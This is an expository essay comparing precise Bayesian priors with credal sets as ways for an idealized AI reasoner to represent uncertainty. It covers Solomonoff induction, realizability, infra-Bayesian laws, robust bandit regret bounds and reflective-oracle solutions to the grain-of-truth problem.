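# Precise priors or credal sets: how an idealized AI reasoner should represent uncertainty

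## What precise priors and credal sets are

A precise prior is a single probability distribution over hypotheses, which an agent holds before it sees the evidence. This is the standard Bayesian way to represent uncertainty. The main alternative is a credal set, a set of distributions that the agent does not choose among. Suppose the question is whether the world's mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. An agent with a precise prior gives this a single probability, perhaps 0.75, while an agent with a credal set may have only a range, say from 0.5 to 0.9. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), and it illustrates the objection to precise priors that no one's evidence seems to favour 0.75 over 0.75001.

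Defenders of precise probabilities think a better reasoner would arrive at a single number instead of a range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people fall short of precise beliefs only because they lack computing power and insight into their own minds. Defenders of credal sets think that even an agent without these limits could lack the evidence to justify a single number. Learning theory adds a separate worry that the truth may not be among the hypotheses a learner has to start from, which applies even to very powerful agents.

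### One distribution

A prior P gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h). When the agent receives evidence e, it updates by Bayes' rule, P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e), which shifts probability toward hypotheses that made the evidence likely. It then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

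The reasoner still needs a prior to start from, and the best-known ideal answer is Solomonoff induction. It supposes that coin flips write the program for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a sequence of observations is the chance that the machine's output begins with that sequence. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so worlds with short descriptions count for more. Marcus Hutter's AIXI combines this kind of prior with a rule for acting. It considers every computable environment, weights each by the length of its program, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate what it would do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI was meant to serve as a formal gold standard for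 artificial general intelligence.

### When the truth is missing

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses it can consider. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in that class. A prior has a "grain of truth", a term from game theory, if it gives the true environment a probability above zero.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a Bayesian agent's prior contains a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the true distribution, even in a world whose future does not resemble its past. A footnote in Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that this convergence covers only what happens under the policy the agent actually follows. The agent can stay wrong forever about what would have happened had it acted differently.

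Gelb also has an example of what can go wrong without realizability, and it is small enough to check by hand. An agent watches a series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, and it starts out treating every bias as equally likely. Its forecasts then follow Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin really does have a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. (Strictly, a uniform prior over a continuum gives each single bias probability zero, so there is no grain of truth even here. But the true bias is in the class, and the law of large numbers does the rest.)

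If the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, no hypothesis in the class describes the sequence. The forecast still settles near 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best any fixed bias could do.

If the runs double in length, the agent's forecast never settles. Say the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. After the four heads the agent has seen 5 heads in 7 flips, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, and eight tails follow. By then it has seen 5 heads in 15 flips and gives heads 6/17, or about 0.35, and sixteen heads follow. The forecast for heads is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads and close to 1/3 at the end of every long run of tails. The agent also favours the wrong side for longer as the runs grow. It favours heads for the first three flips in the run of eight tails, and for the first eleven in the run of 32. More data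 cannot help, because the flips are independent under every hypothesis in the class.

By one measure, this is not very bad. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that Bayesian updating keeps one guarantee even where realizability fails. Each hypothesis h can be treated as an expert whose forecasts the agent initially weights by the prior probability P(h). If the agent scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, its total loss can exceed an expert's by at most log(1/P(h)). An expert with a starting weight of one in a thousand can therefore get ahead by at most about ten bits, however many forecasts are made. A similar bound holds for the doubling coin, although with a continuum of biases the permitted gap grows slowly with the number of flips. The agent forecasts about as well as the best fixed bias, or better, but even the best fixed bias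 forecasts this coin poorly.

Without realizability, most of the other properties one would want from a learner are no longer guaranteed. Demski and Garrabrant note that its posterior can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and its estimate of even a mean can be arbitrarily far off. The problem is worse for an agent that acts, because the optimality results they cite for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

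Expanding the coin-watcher's hypothesis class to include the alternating coin, the doubling coin and every other computable process gives more or less Solomonoff's prior. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, gives a reason why this doesn't work for an agent that is part of the world it models. In the paper's example, Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside it, can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. A complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would already be as big as Emmy, leaving no room for the rest of the world. So she cannot hold even one fully detailed hypothesis that is true. AIXI is in Alexei's position because the environments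 it considers are computable and it is not, so any world containing an AIXI falls outside AIXI's hypothesis class. The objection is that the theory defines good reasoning only for agents bigger than their world, which is separate from the accepted point that AIXI would take too much computation to run.

Other agents cause the same problem for reasons unrelated to size. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes Alice and Bob playing a known game, each assuming that the other's strategy lies in some class H. Each wants low regret, which means losing little reward relative to a stated benchmark. But a strategy that achieves this against everything in H may itself lie outside H, and if both players use such a strategy, both of their assumptions are false. Enlarging H may not help, because a strategy that achieves low regret against the larger class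 may lie outside that class too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) does give a class that avoids this regress, using an idealized device called a reflective oracle.

An agent can sometimes learn a function that it can't feasibly compute, as a reader's comment under Gelb's post shows. Suppose a hidden function is one of two: it gives either the size of a graph's largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are generally infeasible to compute on large graphs. But a learner can tell which function it is by asking for its value on a single graph, in which all n points are connected to each other. The value is n in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replied that this is true but mostly immaterial. In the example, the learner only had to choose between two functions,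 one of which was known to be right. It seems very unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that a machine can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the real universe.

### Many distributions

A credal set, a term that goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Convex means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. Closed means that the set includes its limits, so a range from 0.5 to 0.9 includes both 0.5 and 0.9. A precise prior is a credal set with one member, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance. Most of what economists call ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, lies between these extremes, where the agent knows something about the chances but assigns no single probability.

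A credal set is like a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. On the usual rule, every member updates separately by Bayes' rule. This can lead to dilation, where a credence widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, and to dynamic inconsistency, where the agent drops a plan it preferred beforehand. In infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning and choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, each hypothesis can itself be a credal set.

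The distributions in a credal set can rank options differently, so a credal set needs its own decision rule. An option's lower expectation is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. The more permissive maximality rule allows an option unless some other option has higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

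In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares these rules on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Four of his options are enough to show that the rules give different results.

| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
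| C | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |

A maximin agent takes C, the sure payment. Maximality rules out only D, which does worse than C at every probability in the range, and leaves the agent free to pick any of the other three. But no single distribution recommends C. A is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, and B is best if it is above 0.4, so an agent with any precise prior in the range would turn C down. Levi's own rule, E-admissibility, also excludes C, since it permits only options that are best under at least one distribution in the set. Maximin makes good sense if an adversary gets to pick the distribution after seeing the agent's choice. Without an adversary, taking C looks more like buying insurance, and one can reasonably doubt whether that insurance is worth buying.

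### Ellsberg's urn

Many people do seem willing to accept it. The classic example comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of the following bets pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise. The probability of blue, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Wins on | Expected value | Lower expectation |
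|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | b | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. No precise prior fits this pattern. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring I to II means r > b. Preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, and subtracting y gives b > r, which contradicts the first preference. This argument doesn't depend on the number of red balls. Maximin gives both preferences, because the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for I and 0 for II, and 2/3 for IV and 1/3 for III. Maximality allows the pattern but doesn't predict it. Since b may be above or below 1/3, neither bet in either pair is better under every distribution, so the agent may choose either one both times.

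In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) stressed that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that nobody can infer even rough probabilities from them. He was challenging Leonard Savage's axioms, which were and still are the standard foundation for expected utility with a personal prior. Savage himself violated the axioms when Ellsberg tried problems like this one on him.

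Ellsberg's urn gives only limited support for credal sets, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern appeared less often than its reputation suggests, and some people consistently prefer the ambiguous bets, which does not fit maximin. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer an explanation that does not require credal sets. People offered a bet in ordinary life have good reason to suspect that the other side knows something they don't, and an agent whose precise prior includes this suspicion can make Ellsberg's choices too. People's choices in these experiments also don't settle what an ideal agent should do.

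The normative case needs axioms, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) supplied them for maximin. They keep most of the usual conditions on preference, including completeness, which requires that the agent can rank any two options and which maximality gives up. They weaken independence. The standard version requires that if an agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h yields the same result in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires that if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. They prove that a preference ordering meets all these conditions exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions represent it by the maximin rule. The set is unique unless the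 agent is indifferent between all options.

In their working paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) give up full independence because it ignores hedging, which the urn illustrates. A bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent takes, the chance of winning is b/2 + (2/3 − b)/2, which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The maximin agent therefore prefers the toss to either bet. Full independence forbids this preference. Since the agent is indifferent between blue and yellow, mixing blue with yellow would have to be exactly as good as mixing yellow with yellow, which is just the bet on yellow. For an agent with a precise prior that treats the two colours alike, the toss is no better than either bet, because the agent already put the chance of winning each one at 1/3.

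## The case for credal sets

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms show that an agent can follow the maximin rule and still have orderly preferences, but they don't give a reason to hold a credal set. Defenders of credal sets offer two arguments, either of which could succeed even if the other failed. Philosophers mostly argue that some evidence is too unspecific to justify any single number. Kosoy and Appel argue that realizability fails, meaning that the true world is not among the reasoner's hypotheses, and they try to get around this with hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

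### Evidence too unspecific for a number

Suppose an agent knows nothing about the bias of a coin. The usual precise prior is meant to represent this ignorance and treats every bias as equally likely. The philosopher James Joyce points out in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that this prior also makes every number of heads in 100 tosses equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then exactly 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Nothing the agent knows about the coin supports such a precise probability. Joyce thinks the agent should instead keep every distribution that its evidence leaves open.

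Scott Sturgeon's version of the principle is that a credence should be as sharp as the evidence for it, so fuzzy evidence warrants a fuzzy credence at best. Isaac Levi compared having a fuzzy credence to suspending judgment. He thought an agent with no grounds for choosing between two probability distributions could keep an open mind about them, just as it could with two theories.

An agent with a complete precise prior has settled in advance how probable every hypothesis is given every possible body of evidence. In *The Bayesian and the Dogmatist* (2007), Brian Weatherson argues, on grounds of modesty, that a reasoner may have to learn from experience how strongly some evidence bears on some hypotheses. He builds a model that uses sets of distributions to allow this kind of learning.

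Robust Bayesian statisticians also work with sets of priors, but for a different reason. They assume that one prior is right but that they can't identify it, so they check whether their conclusions change across a set of candidates. Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) supplied much of the field's mathematics, rejected this interpretation and held that there may be no right prior to find and that the set itself is the belief.

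The two readings can differ on what belongs in the set. Suppose two coins are known to be independent, and either both have a 0.1 chance of heads or both have a 0.9 chance. The average of these two distributions gives each coin a 0.5 chance of heads, but it gives two heads a probability of 0.41 rather than the 0.25 that independence requires. A robust Bayesian who is sure of independence would exclude this average, but a credal set must contain it because credal sets are convex. The difference does not affect a maximin agent's choices because, as Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, adding averages to a set never changes an option's lower expectation.

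The case for credal sets is supposed to hold for ideal reasoners too. DiGiovanni (2025), *Should you go with your best guess?*, includes an appendix, written mostly by Jesse Clifton, about an agent that can instantly compute the expected utility of any policy under any prior. Such an agent still needs a way to choose a prior. Even if it spreads its credence evenly, it has to choose which quantity to spread it over. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 in length. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over lengths, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than 1/2 is 1/2. The probability is 1/4 if it uses face areas and 1/8 if it uses volumes.

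Solomonoff's prior weights hypotheses by simplicity instead of evenly, but Clifton objects that its measure of simplicity, program length, depends on the programming language. For any finite run of data, there is some language in which "all emeralds turn blue tomorrow" has a shorter program than "emeralds stay green". Excluding contrived languages still leaves many natural ones, each with its own prior. Clifton suggests keeping a set of these priors. Their predictions tend to agree given enough data, so the choice of language matters most when data are scarce.

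An obvious objection is that a range from 0.5 to 0.9 contains two arbitrary numbers, while a single estimate of 0.75 contains one. DiGiovanni largely accepts this. He thinks that the edges of a belief are vague and that any formal set will be somewhat arbitrary, but less so than a single distribution. A commenter under his post replied that nobody has a principled standard for how well supported a distribution must be to be included in the set. That seems right, so the argument from arbitrariness favours credal sets only as the less arbitrary option.

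### Would an AI pause lower the risk?

DiGiovanni asks whether working toward a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. It could also come too early for anyone to learn much about dangerous systems, let computing power accumulate and lead to a sudden leap afterwards, or hold back only the careful developers. His imagined reasoner considers these possibilities carefully but cannot conclude that a pause is more likely to help than to harm, less likely, or equally likely.

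A little new evidence shows how this differs from a credence of 1/2. An open letter calling for a pause had nearly 34,000 signatures, and suppose it now has 40,000. An agent that was exactly balanced should now lean toward the pause, but DiGiovanni's reasoner shouldn't, which philosophers call insensitivity to mild sweetening. Suppose the probability that a pause helps ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the new signatures are 1.05 times as likely if it helps as if it doesn't. Updating every distribution moves the range to about 0.31 to 0.71, which still includes 1/2. Evidence would have to favour the pause by a factor of more than 7/3 to lift the whole range above 1/2.

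DiGiovanni's decision rule is maximality, so here the agent may either work for a pause or not. It can decide on other grounds, such as moral constraints that don't depend on total consequences. He doesn't think it should pick at random or fall back on a best guess. Some research also becomes less valuable, because studying the tractable parts of the question won't help if the intractable parts are enough to keep the range on both sides of 1/2.

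The same reasoning can apply to many other choices. DiGiovanni cites Andreas Mogensen's comparison of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of sick children. Bednets may increase population growth, which affects resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the risk of extinction. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour Make-A-Wish, so maximality permits an agent that cares impartially about the whole future to donate to either charity. This predicament is called cluelessness.

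Some philosophers think that result refutes imprecise credences. DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives sensible guidance about limited goals, since wandering blindly into the road is more dangerous than using the pavement under every plausible distribution. He attributes the problem to the enormous scope of impartial consequentialism. He says he hasn't shown that beliefs about the far future should be this indeterminate, and he offers the pause only as an illustration.

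He also says he is making more than the infra-Bayesian point about environments more complex than the agent. His reasoner could have the truth in its hypothesis class and still not know how to weigh the hypotheses. His decision rule is also different: he uses maximality, while infra-Bayesians use maximin.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Appel and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presents the theory as a solution to the failure of realizability. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that reinforcement learning had little theory for settings where realizability fails, and that she and Appel borrowed their tools from the decision theorists and economists who study imprecise probability. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* quotes her complaint that ordinary Bayesian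 learners have only computationally simple hypotheses, and so are wrongly certain that the world is computationally simple.

Gelb lists several reasons why alignment researchers should care. An AI runs on hardware that other parts of the world can alter. An AI that rewrites itself or builds a successor needs a model of itself, as Emmy does. Two agents also can't both model each other perfectly, because if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then a perfect model of Omega would give Bob a perfect model of himself. The underlying worry is about guarantees. Kosoy's research programme aims to prove theorems about what an AI will do over time in an unknown environment, and a theorem that assumes realizability doesn't apply to an AI in the real world.

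Learning theorists' standard response to non-realizable settings is agnostic learning. It requires no assumptions about the environment, but it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in some fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak point out that it can be computationally infeasible even for simple prediction problems, and that in reinforcement learning it usually needs far too much data.

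Infra-Bayesians change the hypotheses instead. In an endless sequence of bits, for example, every even-numbered bit might be 1 while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the agent could ever compute. A precise hypothesis has to include probabilities for the odd bits as well, and those probabilities will be more or less arbitrary. A credal set can contain every distribution on which the even bits are always 1, without constraining the odd bits. For a bet that pays 1 if the next bit is 1, the set's lower expectation is 1 on even bits and 0 on odd ones. Infra-Bayesians call a partial hypothesis of this kind a law.

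A precise prior can sometimes manage without laws, though. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, asks whether the odd bits could mislead Solomonoff induction, for instance if they spelled out in Morse code that some later even bit will be an exception. He reports that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff induction does learn that the even bits are 1, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. When he wrote, nobody knew whether it also succeeds if the even bits are 1 only with some fixed probability. He thinks it shouldn't take a hard theorem to show that a learner picks up such an obvious regularity. That is a fair point about how natural the theory is, but it doesn't show that the precise learner fails.

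### Omega's bet

Gelb describes a case in which the precise learner seems to fail. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega asks one of them, and the other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows the answers and can predict how the player would bet on each question.

Bob's precise prior gives him a 50% chance of being right, whichever question he hears. He expects to make 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars a round, so he bets. But whenever Bob would get one of the two questions wrong, Omega asks that one. Bob wins only when he would have been right on both, which has probability 1/4, so his true expectation is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round.

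Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every joint distribution that keeps the four combinations equally likely, with no limits on how Omega picks the question. Suppose she plans to bet yes on both questions. Under one of these distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever at least one answer is no, so her expected payoff is also −0.475. Every other pair of bets has a negative expected payoff under some distribution in the set. Declining is worth 0 under all of them, so she declines under the maximin rule.

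Gelb concludes that Bob can escape only by giving up the assumption that his bet has no influence on the true answer. This seems too strong. Bob only has to suspect that Omega picks questions by predicting his bets, which is exactly what the story says Omega does. If he gives that more than about a 9.5% chance, and otherwise expects a fair game, then betting has a negative expected value and he declines. (He does have to evaluate his whole plan before he hears the question. If he waits, and then treats the true answer as fixed whatever he does, one side of the bet will always look at least even.)

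The example also assumes that Omega can predict everything. If Ingrid can toss a coin that Omega can't foresee and bet accordingly, she is right half the time whichever question she gets. Betting this way is worth 0.05 a round under every distribution in her set, so she should bet after all. The coin works as a hedge, like tossing a coin to choose between betting on blue and yellow in Ellsberg's urn.

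So Bob's trouble comes from his particular prior, and the dispute is over whether any prior could cover all such cases. Omega might cheat only on Tuesdays, or only against players who are ahead. For each possibility, Bob needs a hypothesis that fits it well enough, while Ingrid's single law covers them all. But that law also leads her to turn down an honest quizmaster who picks questions by tossing a coin, so she loses the chance to make 0.05 a round. She can avoid this only if she has a more specific law about honest quizmasters and can learn that it is true.

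### Learning against a worst case

To say whether an agent has learned a law, Kosoy needs a definition of regret that suits laws. She uses bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and sees the outcome. In her version, which later papers call robust bandits, each hypothesis h gives each arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis, h\*, is true. Each round, the learner picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution in h\*(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it.

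Let v\*(x) be the lower expectation of arm x's reward under h\*, and let V\* be the highest v\*(x) of any arm. The regret over T rounds is then

R = T × V\* − (expected total reward).

A maximin agent that knew h\* could guarantee V\* per round on average. Regret is what the learner loses compared with that guarantee. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

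This benchmark can be quite low. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the law specifies only that the other pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9. Then V\* is 0.5, and a learner that always plays the first arm has no regret, even if the second pays 90% of the time. But several laws can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that a learner with low regret on every law in its class must do about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees. If "the second arm pays 90% of the time" is in the class and true, the learner has to take advantage of it. They don't use the more demanding benchmark of the best action in hindsight because, in some environments with changing states, regret by that standard grows exponentially with the number of steps.

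Kosoy proved that for certain classes with a roughly linear structure, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. One of her examples is a city that resets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a stable average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. A law can specify the average number of trips without specifying the split. Standard bandit theory doesn't cover this case because the city has neither a stable distribution of traffic nor rewards that vary smoothly with the settings, and the theory would need one or the other.

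Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of decision problems and identified which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as T raised to some power below 1. Whether a class qualifies depends roughly on how much reward a learner may have to give up while the laws it hasn't ruled out still resemble its current beliefs. In Kosoy's linear setting, they improved the regret bound so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than its square. For a standard type of reinforcement learning with an adversary, they reduced the bound's growth from T^(2/3) to √T. However, they gave no computationally efficient algorithms.

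In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave an algorithm for a linear case with regret of about √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, and a law consists of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it has reason to think possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case within the ellipsoid and plays it until the results stray too far outside. Then it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement adds so much volume that only about log T of them can happen. Their own first algorithm had regret of T^(2/3), and they credit the improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

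The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) or letting the arms form a general polytope. No efficient algorithm then exists unless P = NP, even for an agent that already knows the true law and only has to find its best arm. When there are only a few arms, older algorithms for adversarial bandits already suffice. So the set of problems that only robust bandit algorithms are proven to solve efficiently is still small.

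### How detailed the laws have to be

All these theorems assume that the class contains a true law. The law that permits everything is always true, so including it satisfies the assumption, but it guarantees only the worst possible outcome. The learner needs a law that is both true and useful, and Matolcsi doubts that useful laws can be much less detailed than the full descriptions they are meant to replace.

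A numerical example makes his argument easier to follow. Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits it can't affect. It loses 3 points for each 1 and nothing for each 0. Every turn it can also take a foolish action, which loses it 1 more point and achieves nothing. Each of its laws restricts the probability of a 1 to some fixed range. One possible policy is to act foolishly as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and sensibly forever after the first break in the pattern.

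This policy has low regret under every law in the class. The pattern will probably break before long unless the range is all of 0 to 1. In that case, the adversary could keep the pattern going, but the agent would then lose only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 a turn, compared with 3 under a string of 1s. Because the benchmark is the worst case, the policy still has low regret. But if the real world happens to alternate, the agent will behave foolishly for as long as it runs.

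Adding the law "every second bit is 0" rules the policy out, since the agent could then guarantee a loss of 1.5. A law can also help when it describes the sequence only partly. Matolcsi considers bits that are 1 only at square-free positions, meaning positions not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. About 61% of positions qualify. The simpler law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 allows 1s in two thirds of positions, which gives a benchmark loss of 2 a turn. A policy that acts foolishly on the square-free sequence would lose about 2.82, so a low-regret learner can't act that way. This improves on classical theory, in which a hypothesis that only partly fits the sequence provides no such protection.

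But the protection depends on how much the mistake adds to the agent's loss. If acting foolishly added only 0.1, the flawed policy would lose about 1.92 a turn, less than the benchmark of 2, and the same law would no longer exclude it. To rule out small mistakes, the agent needs laws that account for nearly all the good things that happen to it. Matolcsi imagines an agent that knows a hot stove burns but loses its guarantee of staying away from the stove because the weather is unexpectedly nice.

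One suggested remedy is a law that limits how bad everything else can be on average. Matolcsi replies that such a law needs a time frame. A limit on the average over every ten turns, for example, is false in a world where the good and bad runs keep getting longer, as with Gelb's doubling coin. A limit over the agent's whole life can't be tested until most of that life is over.

A commenter on the post also replied that no natural learning algorithm would touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis recommended it. That may well be true, but then the agent's good behaviour comes from the algorithm rather than the regret bound, and provable guarantees were the reason for wanting laws. In 2023 Matolcsi judged the general guarantees "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might be a step toward better ones. The bandit theorems since then give much sharper bounds, but they take the hypothesis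 class as given. Nobody has yet described a class of laws that is detailed enough to be useful in the real world and small enough for an agent to learn.

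## The case for a single prior

Researchers in universal AI, the tradition of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, have tried to widen the hypothesis class until it contains the truth, rather than replace full hypotheses with laws. The main obstacle is that a good strategy against a class of strategies may lie outside that class, as in Alice and Bob's problem.

Some small classes avoid this. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' assumptions are true. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no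 longer in the class.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. A reflective oracle may answer at random if the true probability is exactly p, and this prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the rules allow the random answer.

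The class of strategies that a program can follow with the help of such an oracle includes every computable strategy. To find its best response, a Bayesian player has to know whether one action has a higher expected reward than another. It can ask the oracle, because its beliefs are about programs that use the oracle. If the actions are equally good, a random answer does no harm. A program that uses the oracle can therefore follow the best response, so the best response is also in the class.

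Having a grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If the players also have to learn what game they are in, a Bayesian may avoid an action that it thinks could be ruinous, and so never find out that the action was safe. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore proved their main result for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Such agents explore enough to converge on a near-equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing strategy. (The same exploration could be a serious problem in a world where some actions really are ruinous.)

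Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully solve the original problem, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed for Bayesian players. Their definition of a grain of truth requires that a player's beliefs not rule out anything that has a positive probability, and that the class contain a best response to those beliefs. They prove that their class meets both conditions and that Bayesian players in a known, repeated game then converge to a near-equilibrium. The whole construction is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are.

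Meulemans and colleagues extended the approach to agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. The class includes all computable universes and still has a grain of truth. Simpler universes get more weight, and a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so these agents expect others to resemble them. Such an agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy because it expects the copy to make the same choice. This removes AIXI's assumption that the agent stands outside its world, but Emmy is still too small to hold a full model of her world.

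Wyeth and colleagues write that they "solve the long-standing grain of truth problem", while Kosoy and Pathak wrote in October 2026 that it "remains open" despite the progress with reflective oracles. They seem to mean different things by a solution. Wyeth and colleagues wanted a broad class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, and they proved that one exists. Kosoy and Pathak want a class that is "general and natural" and contains its own learner, and their paper is about learners that run in a feasible amount of time. The reflective-oracle class is certainly general, but no computer can run its best strategies exactly, and all the players must use the same oracle, which is a strong assumption about agents that don't know each other. The theorems show that Bayesian agents can, in principle, have consistent beliefs about each other, but they don't supply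 a prior that a real agent could use.

### The missing probability

Solomonoff's prior isn't quite a probability distribution. Some of the programs it covers stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the next observation can add up to less than 1. No algorithm can identify and remove all these programs. Theorists often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that interpreting it as total ignorance about what happens next is just as natural. The agent's beliefs then form a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability.

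Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to an outcome worth 10 and 0.3 to an outcome worth 4, leaving 0.2 unassigned. If these are the only possible outcomes, the worst case assigns the remaining 0.2 to the second, and the lower expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.0. If the 0.2 is instead the probability of death, and death is worth 0, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2. Solomonoff proposed, roughly, to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 7.75.

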